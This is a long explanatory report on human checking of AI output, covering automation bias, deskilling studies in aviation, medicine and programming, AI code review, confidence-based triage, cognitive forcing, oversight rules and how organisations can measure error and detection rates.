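If people caught 90% of the old tool's errors and the new tool makes a fifth as many, the same number of errors get through when the detection rate falls to 50%, because people then miss five times the share of them. At 60%, fewer errors get through than before, though most of the possible gain is lost. At 40%, more get through than before.

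In general, if the error rate falls from *e*₁ to *e*₂ and the detection rate starts at *d*₁, the break-even detection rate is

1 − (*e*₁ / *e*₂) × (1 − *d*₁)

If a tool makes a fifth as many errors, fewer will get through even if everyone stops checking, unless people were catching at least 80% of errors before. Most of the detection rates in the planted-error studies were far below 80%, from about 14% for dangerous commands to 46% for the most experienced radiologists. The gain is therefore most at risk where people check well now.

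None of these studies shows that a better AI caused detection to fall by as much as from 90% to 40%. Parasuraman's experiment found a gap of almost that size, but it was between variable reliability (82%) and constant reliability (33%), not between a worse machine and a better one. Among Anthropic's testers, the detection rate fell by more than two thirds during a session, but only from 17% to 5%, and the error rate did not change. Dell'Acqua did vary the AI's quality, but the recruiters' overall accuracy differed by only about a point. A proper test would follow careful checkers for months while their tool improved, which none of these studies did.

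A large fall in the share of errors people catch could also be a sensible response to a better tool. In Lijo's model, people who know a tool's true error rate check just long enough to bring missed errors down to the threshold below which more checking isn't worth the time. If that threshold is 1% of outputs and an error takes five minutes to find on average, they should check each output for 11.5 minutes when 10% are wrong, and catch 90% of the errors. When 2% are wrong, they should check for 3.5 minutes and catch 50%. The better tool saves them eight minutes per output but doesn't reduce the number of missed errors.

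If people wrongly believe that the tool errs less than 1% of the time, they will stop checking, and twice as many errors will get through as before. Underestimating the tool's reliability does much less harm. In Lijo's example with a threshold of 0.85%, if the tool is wrong 10% of the time, people who overestimate its reliability tenfold lose an average of 33.5 minutes per output, including the time lost to errors they miss, while those who underestimate it tenfold lose seven minutes.

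## Does relying on AI weaken the skill needed to check it?

People who rely on AI for years may become less able to catch its mistakes. A skill can fade when people stop practising it, and newcomers who have always had the tool may never learn it. People may also keep a skill but stop applying it. For example, the volunteers in Parasuraman's 1993 experiment could read their gauges but missed most of the faults when they had other work to do.

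| What happens to the skill | Who is most at risk | How they perform without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| It fades | Experienced people, gradually | Worse than they used to, until they practise again |
| They never learn it | Newcomers | Worse than people who trained without the tool |
| They stop applying it | Anyone, possibly within hours | As well as before, once they make the effort |

### Do pilots forget how to fly?

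Bainbridge predicted in 1983 that people who only supervise a machine would be out of practice when they had to take over. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested this with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying time, most of it in highly automated aircraft.

The 16 pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. During the arrival, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 2% of cases with the autopilot and 10% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet only two of them ever practised with the autopilot off and without the flight director, which shows pilots how to steer.

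The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that goes with flying. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, they remembered how to use the older radio equipment but often lost track of where they were or what came next. Seven misjudged the point at which they should have abandoned the landing, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude. Only one pilot made no significant navigation errors.

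The researchers also secretly turned off the warnings for instrument failures and gave each pilot a faulty altimeter. All 16 noticed something was wrong, but five didn't compare the faulty altimeter with the others in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their altitude. Checking a report or a computer program is more like this task than like steering, because the checker has to know what should come next and work out why something looks odd.

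The study can't show that the pilots had become worse, because nobody had given them the same test earlier in their careers. An older experiment is better evidence that skills fade. Mengelkoch and colleagues (1971) trained pilots and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still handle the controls well, but were much worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of the flight.

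About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots who reported more mind-wandering made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The researchers suggest that these pilots had lost the habit of following what the flight computer did, so their skills had faded. But the pilots may still have had the skills and failed to apply them because they were concentrating less during the test.

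### Did AI make doctors worse at finding growths?

The best-known evidence from medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marked suspected growths on the screen but was switched on only on certain days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after.

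Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

Other factors may explain some of the fall in detection. The number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more patients from the waiting list. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on inspection time. The new patients may also have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture. Detection fell most at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, which could partly be chance, since a more ordinary quarter tends to follow an unusually good one.

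In the later months, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations that used AI. That is also below the original 28.4%, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. If AI helped when it was on and the patients were similar, the rate should have been higher than before. The low figure suggests that something besides the doctors' unaided skill had changed.

The fall may also have mattered less for patients than it seems. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, found per examination was about the same before and after (0.062 and 0.063). But these growths are rare, so the study could have missed a real change.

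Even if AI caused the whole fall, three months is a short time for doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues themselves argue, to rule out other trends, that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in that time. They favour the explanation that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and focused without it, which would mean they still had the skill but applied it less. They cite an experiment in which doctors who read mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

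#### What happened when Norwegian doctors stopped using AI?

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
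|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was gone. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest loss. These doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose skill. The inexperienced doctors had gained well over a year of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some harm from the AI.

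The two studies can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear after doctors stop using AI. If doctors recover quickly, it is more likely that they had stopped applying the skill than that they had lost it.

The evidence that AI causes lasting deskilling in doctors is therefore weak. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence only in the Polish study, which its researchers have since described as hypothesis-generating. Yet in a 2026 survey of US health workers reported by Scientific American, 77% of physicians worried that they would lose their skills by over-relying on AI.

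### Do newcomers learn less when AI does the work?

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this in a randomised trial for Anthropic. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library (ready-made code) that none of them had used before. Half could ask for help from an AI assistant that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

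People who had used AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others, according to Anthropic. The AI users finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding bugs, the skill they would most need to check AI-written code. People without AI ran into more errors during the tasks (a median of three, compared with one) and probably learned from fixing them.

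How people used the AI seemed to matter a great deal:

| Way of using AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
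| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who asked the AI for explanations scored about as well as those without AI, or better. But the groups were tiny, and people chose how to use the AI. Those who wanted to understand Trio may have asked more questions, and perhaps would have scored well anyway.

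The trial also lasted only about an hour, and most participants already had years of programming experience. It shows that people can finish a task with AI without learning much from it, but it doesn't show that juniors who work this way for years become poor reviewers. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further because agents require less human involvement than the chat assistant in the trial.

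AI can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. On a test taken without AI, students who had been allowed to use it scored 6.7 points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead.

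The two trials had different incentives. Shen and Tamkin paid programmers a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as they could, whereas the students knew that their performance would affect their pay. An employer who rewards only speed may therefore get results closer to the programmers' than to the students'. The trials also differed in which parts of the work AI replaced. The students spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information, while the programmers missed out on the errors that would have taught them how Trio works.

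### Do people stop using skills they still have?

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least weekly and collected 936 examples of that use. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking about its output, while people with more confidence in their own skills reported more, according to THE Journal's *Study Finds Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025).

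This could be because trust in AI leads people to stop applying their skills, but it could also be because some tasks are easy. Someone who asks AI to reformat a list may be confident in the result and have little to think about. The survey also didn't test whether people who reported less thinking missed more errors. And people can misjudge their own work with AI. Developers in METR's first trial thought it had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

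The survey provides even less evidence of lasting harm. The 404 Media headline *Microsoft Study Finds AI Makes Human Cognition "Atrophied and Unprepared"* comes from a passage in which the researchers describe a general danger of automation. They didn't measure anyone's ability before and after using AI, so they couldn't have found that it had atrophied.

Experiments give better evidence for reduced effort than for lost skill. Recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment examined applications less thoroughly when they had a better AI, although their ability to read applications had not changed.

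### When does lost skill matter?

Some lost skills are no longer needed. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen to 20 years later, the technology had improved so much that they could deal with many complications without open surgery. The example supports letting some skills go, but those surgeons had another way to fix complications, and someone who can't recognise an AI's mistake may have no other way to deal with it.

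van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, prefer to call the change skill reallocation. Doctors who no longer have to search every frame for growths can pay more attention to other things, such as making sure they have seen the whole bowel. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is missing or misleading.

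By a rough calculation, AI has to be available for more than about 43% of examinations to improve total detection. This assumes that AI lowers unaided detection by 6 percentage points, as in the Polish study, and that detection with AI is 8.1 points above the original level, the average gain in a meta-analysis of 20 trials. But Budzyń and colleagues point out that doctors in those trials may already have been doing worse without AI. If their unaided detection had already fallen by 6 points, detection with AI would be only 2.1 points above the original level, and AI would have to be available for more than about 74% of examinations.

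Skill also matters less if the tool is much better than the person checking it. In one comparison reported by Medical Economics, OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of those cases. Physicians who can diagnose so few of these cases may catch few of the model's mistakes even if they keep all their skills. An automatic check could be more useful, but people would still need enough skill to design it and tell when it fails.

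AI may also let people produce more kinds of work that they can't judge. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers, and 36.9% described using AI for work that had been beyond their reach. Many learned new skills in the process. But Choudhuri warns that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so developers' judgement has to keep up.

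### What evidence would settle the question?

A good trial would randomly assign experienced people to work with or without AI for a year or more, and regularly test both groups without it. The tests should include planted errors and a payment for accuracy. If people who had used AI did worse than the others at work but equally well on the paid tests, they would still have the skill but be neglecting it. If they also did worse on the tests, and improved only after practice, the skill would have faded. A separate trial would have to follow trainees until they were reviewing other people's work, because an hour spent with a new software library can't show the effects of years of training with AI.

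Neither trial would show whether the lost skill was worth keeping. To find out, researchers would have to compare how many AI errors skilled people, less skilled people and automatic checks each miss when reviewing the same work. If skilled people caught hardly any more errors than the others, losing their skill would do little harm. Meanwhile, hospitals could follow the advice of van de Sande and colleagues and record doctors' performance with and without AI separately, since a combined figure can rise while unaided performance falls.

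## Which ways of organising the checking save effort without letting errors through?

A check is worth making if the loss it prevents, on average, is larger than its cost:

Chance the item is wrong × chance the check finds the error × cost if the error escapes > cost of the check

If an output has a 5% chance of being wrong, a check would catch 80% of errors, and a missed error would cost $1,000, the check prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 0.8 × $1,000 = $40, so it is worth paying up to that much for it. If repairing a caught error costs $100, catching it saves only $900, and the limit falls to $36.

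The items most likely to be wrong are not always the ones most worth checking:

| Output | Chance it is wrong | Detection rate | Cost if an error escapes | Most a check is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal email | 10% | 90% | $5 | $0.45 |
| Figure in a client report | 5% | 80% | $1,000 | $40 |
| Change to a payment system | 1% | 50% | $100,000 | $500 |

The cost of a missed error is usually the hardest number to estimate, but a rough guess is enough when the costs differ this much.

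A second check is worth much less. If a first check of the client report finds nothing, the chance that the figure is wrong falls from 5% to about 1%. A second check that would find 80% of the remaining errors is then worth about $8. A second check that would miss every error the first one missed is worth nothing.

### Which outputs can people safely skip?

In *The Checking Problem* (July 2026), Ahuja measured how much work reviewers could save by using a tool's own stated confidence. Four language models did six document tasks from financial services, such as extracting terms from fund documents and screening names against a list. In the plain version, the model only did the task. In another, it also cited a source passage and stated its confidence for each item. In the most elaborate version, it then checked its answers against the source and corrected them.

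Ahuja assumed that reviewers would start with the lowest-confidence items and stop once no more than 1% of all items were expected to still be wrong. Ahuja set the stopping point using half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

| Version | Share of output to review | Model-and-task combinations within the 1% limit | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
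| Citations and stated confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| Citations, confidence and self-check | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

Ahuja concludes that only the self-checking version broke the error limit. But it met the limit in one fewer combination than the version without a self-check, a difference too small to show that self-checking is riskier. With hindsight, reviewers would have had to check 47% of the self-checked output to meet the limit, so part of the apparent saving may have come from stopping the checks too early.

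The 100% checking rate for the plain version is partly a result of the method. The plain tools didn't state their confidence, so Ahuja's reviewers couldn't choose what to skip and had to check everything. Yet these tools extracted fixed fields from fund documents with 100% accuracy. A manager who saw that result in a pilot could reasonably check a small random sample of the output from that task and use the time saved on harder ones.

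Even perfectly calibrated confidence scores save work only if they help separate wrong outputs from right ones (discrimination). For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and a reviewer finds every error in the outputs they check. If the tool gives every output 95% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but the reviewer can only choose at random and must check 800 outputs to leave ten errors on average. A second tool gives 80% confidence to 200 outputs, of which 40 are wrong, and 98.75% to the other 800, of which ten are wrong. It is equally well calibrated, but the reviewer can check only the 200 lower-confidence outputs and leave ten errors.

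Calibration still helps people decide when to stop checking. If a missed error costs $1,000 and a check catches 80% of errors, a check is worth $160 for each of the second tool's less confident outputs and $10 for each of the others. If the tool ranked its outputs correctly but overstated its confidence, reviewers would check in the right order but stop too soon.

In Ahuja's tests, confidence scores discriminated poorly between right and wrong items. In a random pair of one right and one wrong item, the right one had the higher confidence about 63% of the time, against 50% by chance. For summaries of real filings, the figure was 52%. Newer models haven't clearly solved this problem, since the Princeton team found better discrimination on only one of its two benchmarks. Reviewers who skip confident outputs should therefore still check a random sample of them, or they may never notice the errors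 among them.

### What do automated checks catch and miss?

For some kinds of output, automated checking takes much less effort than checking by hand. A test runs a program on chosen examples and compares the results with the expected results, so it finds only errors that affect those examples. A formal proof covers every possible input, but only for the property somebody wrote down. For a payroll program, tests might confirm 20 sample payslips, and a proof might establish that deductions never exceed pay. Neither would expose an outdated tax rate if the person who wrote the checks had assumed the same rate.

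A language model can review work that has no such tests. The best recent evidence on how well this works comes from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, a study by researchers mostly at Microsoft. The researchers traced 1,000 known bugs in 98 open-source projects back to the pull requests that introduced them, then had AI agents review those pull requests without telling them there was a bug. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the code was merged.

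In its top five comments, the best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs. Claude Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, identified 47.7%. People had caught half of the bugs, and Opus 5 caught 79.6% of those and 64.2% of the half that people had missed. People and the agent together would therefore have caught 82.1%. These rates are probably too high for bugs in general, because the test couldn't include bugs that nobody has found yet.

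A review by the best agent cost about $3 and took ten minutes, so by the basic rule it is easily worth having for most code. But the $3 doesn't include the time people spend reading the comments. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations from 2022 to November 2025. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI agents, compared with 56.5% of those from people. Some of the AI suggestions they didn't adopt may have been correct but unimportant, and newer agents may make better ones.

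AI agents reviewing code did worse when the evidence of a bug lay outside the changed lines. On two large private codebases at one company, their performance fell by up to 25.5%. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the change itself, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. The agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Human reviewers were better at spotting hard-to-maintain code, while the agents were better at finding severe bugs.

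Other tests produced much lower detection rates. In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), the best agents caught about a third of 174 known defects. The agents used older models, such as GPT-5.2, and the defects came from different projects, so the two studies don't conflict. One commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, caught only 8.1% of the defects, although 78% of its comments were useful. A team that judged it by how useful its comments were could easily overlook how many defects it missed.

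AI reviewers did worst on instructions written in ordinary language. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied changes to files that tell coding agents how to behave in a project, for example which commands to run. Three AI reviewers raised only 1.3% to 3.9% of the concerns that human reviewers had raised. They mostly missed statements that were untrue, out of date or unnecessary. The AI reviewers had no web access, so they couldn't look up, for instance, whether a software version exists. But many of the missed concerns required a judgement about the project, which a web search wouldn't have settled.

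In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026), a study of 1.02 million pull requests, projects often reached decisions faster when AI agents took part in the review, but review quality did not improve. The study measured quality by warning signs such as very large changes or missing descriptions. It did not count bugs, so it doesn't show whether more errors got through.

### Does a second model catch what the first one missed?

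A reviewer with the same blind spots as the author adds little, even if it is good at finding other errors. An AI agent that misreads "net income" as "gross income" may write tests for its own code that expect the wrong figure. Zhong and colleagues found few conversations in which an agent reviewed code written by an agent, and in 94% of those the agent was reviewing its own code.

Having a different model check the work may help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two fresh reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer.

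Even different models missed many of the same errors. Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85, but they would have found about 96 if their misses had been independent. Some errors are probably hard for any reviewer to see.

The code review study by the Microsoft researchers gives even less reason to expect much benefit from mixing models. One reviewer based on GPT-5.6 Sol found 57% of the bugs in its top five comments. Combining three reviews by that model raised the figure to 61%, and combining three by different models raised it to 60%, at more than three times the cost of a single review. Asking the single reviewer to be more comprehensive raised it to 63% at about the same cost as its original review.

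Checking against different evidence may be more useful than checking with a different model. In one case, all the models approved a faulty condition because they relied on a code comment and a pull request description that both said it did what the developer intended. Running the program could have exposed the error, but agents used only 8% of their turns to run code. Claude Opus 5 ran code more often than the OpenAI models, which helped it find a few bugs that other models missed.

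*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* points out that a second opinion that settles disagreements between people and AI can correct the AI's errors only if the human readers don't make the same ones.

### Does it help to make people think first?

One way to reduce over-reliance is to make people form their own judgement before they see the AI's. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two similar methods, known as cognitive forcing, with 199 people online. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrate and replace it. A simulated AI suggested and explained a replacement, but picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of cases. Some people saw its suggestion at once. Others saw it only after answering themselves, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

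| When the AI picked the wrong ingredient | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People picked the same wrong ingredient | 64% | 48% | – |
| People picked the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those questions. Across all questions, people picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Forcing must therefore have made them slightly worse when the AI was right, by about five percentage points on a rough calculation. Such methods are most useful when following wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting right advice.

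Participants also rated the system as more complex when it forced them to think. They were somewhat less keen to use it, though this could be due to chance. People who liked the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that chooses the most popular design may get more errors. People who enjoy demanding mental tasks got most of the benefit from being forced to think.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias in judging whether psychiatric patients might become violent. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with 214 people who reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding to their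 mental load. Participants found it more helpful to be asked what would happen if a step in the plan changed. Using both prompts together brought no clear benefit.

Making a judgement before seeing a tool's advice doesn't fully protect people from its influence. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimates before seeing the AI's advice. Their final estimates moved towards the advice whether or not it was better than their own. Under time pressure, the AI's advice had almost as much weight as their own estimate (0.48 and 0.50). Without time pressure, the weights were 0.41 and 0.57. A company may therefore gain little by asking for an independent judgement if it leaves no time for one.

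*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record an estimate, the main evidence for it and their confidence before they see the AI's answer. It acknowledges that this could make them cling to a first judgement that is wrong. However, the records would show how often the AI changed people's minds for the worse.

### How can organisations make checking easier?

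People are more likely to fix errors if it takes little effort. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when each correction took extra work. Letting people accept an answer with one click but requiring a written reason to reject it therefore encourages them to let errors through. Effort seems to matter for explanations too. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with a total of 731 people found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking an answer was easier than solving the problem.

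Splitting work into smaller pieces may also help. In the Microsoft researchers' study, when a pull request was one standard deviation larger on a logarithmic scale, the odds that an agent would find its bug were 0.59 times as high. That would lower a 70% chance to about 58%. Larger changes may differ in other ways, so splitting one may not bring the whole gain. Splitting could even hide errors in how the pieces fit together, which agents already find hard to detect. Splitting makes most sense when the parts of a change have little to do with each other.

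#### Who should do the checking?

When many people use the same output, having one person check it properly for everyone saves time. Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, studied a university economics course in which a named teaching assistant checked AI-generated podcasts, questions and study guides before students received them. The first drafts needed corrections before release. If each of the 85 students had checked a guide for ten minutes, the work would have taken about 14 hours in total, and many students would have lacked the knowledge to find the errors.

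With these materials, students scored an estimated 2.3 points higher on a 50-point part of the exam, and the lowest-scoring students gained most. But no group received unchecked AI materials, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from the checks. Students may also have moved revision time from the other half of the course. In interviews, students said the label "AI-generated and academically verified" was a reason to use the material, but they still judged it for themselves.

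Checking takes work even when an organisation doesn't record it. Dang and Nguyen note that universities often leave this kind of work out of their workload calculations. If the assistant has to check materials in unpaid time, the university saves money at the assistant's expense, and the checks may get shorter as other duties grow.

Paying checkers for accuracy as well as time may help, but probably not enough by itself. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who saw AI advice answered "I don't know" 1% of the time when no money was at stake and 7% of the time when money was at stake. People without AI advice gave that answer 35% of the time, even with no money at stake.

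#### When should organisations limit how much comes in?

The drop in human review at the software company that doubled its output suggests that too much work can overwhelm even skilled checkers. Limiting new work can protect the time available for each check.

Consider a team with 20 hours a week for checking. It can spend 30 minutes on each of 40 documents or 20 minutes on each of 60. If 5% of the documents contain an error that takes 15 minutes to find on average, Lijo's search model gives these results:

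| Documents per week | Minutes per check | Detection rate | Escaped errors per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 86% | 0.27 |
| 60 | 20 | 74% | 0.79 |

Accepting 50% more documents almost triples the number of escaped errors. The limit prevents 0.52 escaped errors a week, but the team accepts 20 fewer documents, which may be worth more. If each extra document is worth $50, the team gives up $1,000 a week, so the limit pays only if an escaped error costs more than about $1,900. Instead of refusing documents, the team could check the risky ones carefully and the others briefly.

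Limits are fairer when they target unchecked work, as arXiv's penalty for nonexistent references does. But somebody has to find those references, so the penalty saves moderators less time per paper than a cap does.

### Do rules that require human oversight make AI safer?

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, including by understanding a system's limits, overriding its output and stopping it. The people responsible for oversight must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, their tendency to rely too much on the system.

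These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For systems built into products, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to the leasing industry body Leaseurope.

Awareness of automation bias is unlikely to be enough, since training didn't protect the physicians in Pakistan from wrong recommendations. Article 14 also requires systems to allow effective oversight, which is more demanding, but it sets no minimum rate for detecting errors.

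Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that rules requiring officials to oversee these tools can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect. Yet the rules can make a faulty tool seem acceptable, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, even if that official rarely notices the tool's mistakes. When something goes wrong, the official may get the blame, although somebody else chose the tool. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public has a say.

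Defenders of oversight rules can reply that oversight can be tested. An agency could put 20 wrong recommendations into its officials' normal work and count how many they reject. If they reject 18, their true detection rate is probably between 70% and 97%. If they reject only five, it is probably below 47%, and the agency can't honestly present their approval as a strong safeguard. The agency would also have to count how many correct recommendations they reject.

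*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives a reason not to rely on sign-offs alone. In open-source AI research projects, human reviewers have been making fewer comments per thousand lines of code, which suggests they are paying less attention. The paper proposes comprehension audits as a safeguard. For example, a reviewer might have to explain a change they had approved and what could go wrong with it.

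The reply answers only part of Green's criticism, and Green's own proposal already asks for evidence that oversight works. A test can show that officials catch a tool's errors, but not that a government should use the tool at all. Testing also protects nobody if the agency can keep using the tool after its officials fail. A rule that allowed the tool only while officials passed regular tests would be much harder to use as cover for a bad system than one that only requires a person to be present.

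## How can the gap between adoption and reliability be tracked?

Plotting daily AI use at work and the models' time horizons on one chart doesn't reliably show which is rising faster. The first is a percentage of people and the second a number of hours, so whoever draws the chart can put either curve on top by choosing the scales. The tasks differ too, since employees mostly use AI to write, edit and search, while the tests mostly involve software.

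Even a benchmark made of office tasks wouldn't show how often AI tools make mistakes at work, because people choose which tasks to delegate. Suppose a tool gets 95% of simple tasks and 60% of hard ones right, and a year later it gets 99% and 80% right. If hard tasks grow from 10% to 60% of what people delegate over that year, the share of delegated work that is wrong rises from 8.5% to 12.4%, even though the tool has improved at both kinds of task.

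Trends in AI adoption and AI errors can describe different people, as they do in legal work. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, reports that 96% of summer associates at law firms used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier, and that courts have issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material that AI made up. Most of those decisions concern people who represented themselves, so summer associates' growing use of AI can't explain many of them.

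### Which figures are needed?

To see a gap, an organisation needs four series of figures for the same kind of task over the same periods. The symbols come from the earlier formula for escaped errors.

| Series | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Volume acted on (*N*) | Count the outputs that people send, merge or otherwise use |
| Error rate before checking (*e*) | Have experts audit a random sample |
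| Share checked (*c*) and detection rate (*d*) | Log which outputs people check, and plant known errors among them |
| Escaped errors | Audit a random sample of outputs that have passed the checks |

The first three series predict the fourth, but measuring the fourth directly is still worthwhile. If an audit finds twice as many escaped errors as the formula predicts, people may be checking the wrong items, or the planted errors may be easier to find than real ones.

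The volume of AI output is the easiest thing to track, but a count of everything a tool generates would include drafts that people threw away. Many outputs also combine human and AI work. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose ways to track how far AI companies automate their own research. They note that companies may need systems that label which parts of an output came from AI.

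### How many errors does the tool make before anyone checks?

Experts can estimate a tool's reliability by auditing a random sample of its outputs, taken before the ordinary review. They need the original sources, more time than a normal reviewer gets, and the same definition of an error in every audit. Random selection matters because people report only the errors they notice.

Small audits give only rough estimates. If experts find 10 wrong outputs in a sample of 200, the best estimate of the error rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.4% to 9%. A team would have to audit about 430 outputs each time to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 5%, and about 6,700 to detect a fall from 5% to 4%. Most offices can therefore find out whether a tool is bad at a task, but not whether the latest version is slightly better.

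Audit results may also become outdated. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends retesting the affected parts of a system whenever its model, instructions or workflow changes. A chart of error rates should mark each change, so that readers don't mistake the effect of a new model for a trend in the old one.

The Princeton team's reliability measures, which it publishes in an online dashboard, can help with this retesting. One measure from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* is an agent's success rate on reworded instructions divided by its success rate on the original ones, capped at 1. An agent whose success rate falls from 80% to 68% scores 0.85. An office could run the same test on 50 of its own past tasks before switching models, which would matter most where many employees phrase the same request differently. The dashboard covers two benchmarks and has no data on how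 much work people delegate or how well they check it.

### How many errors do the checkers catch?

Airports have for years used a method called threat image projection to measure how often screeners detect threats. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these images. Earlier studies found rates of about 80% to 90%. Under EU rules, many airports require screeners who fall below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

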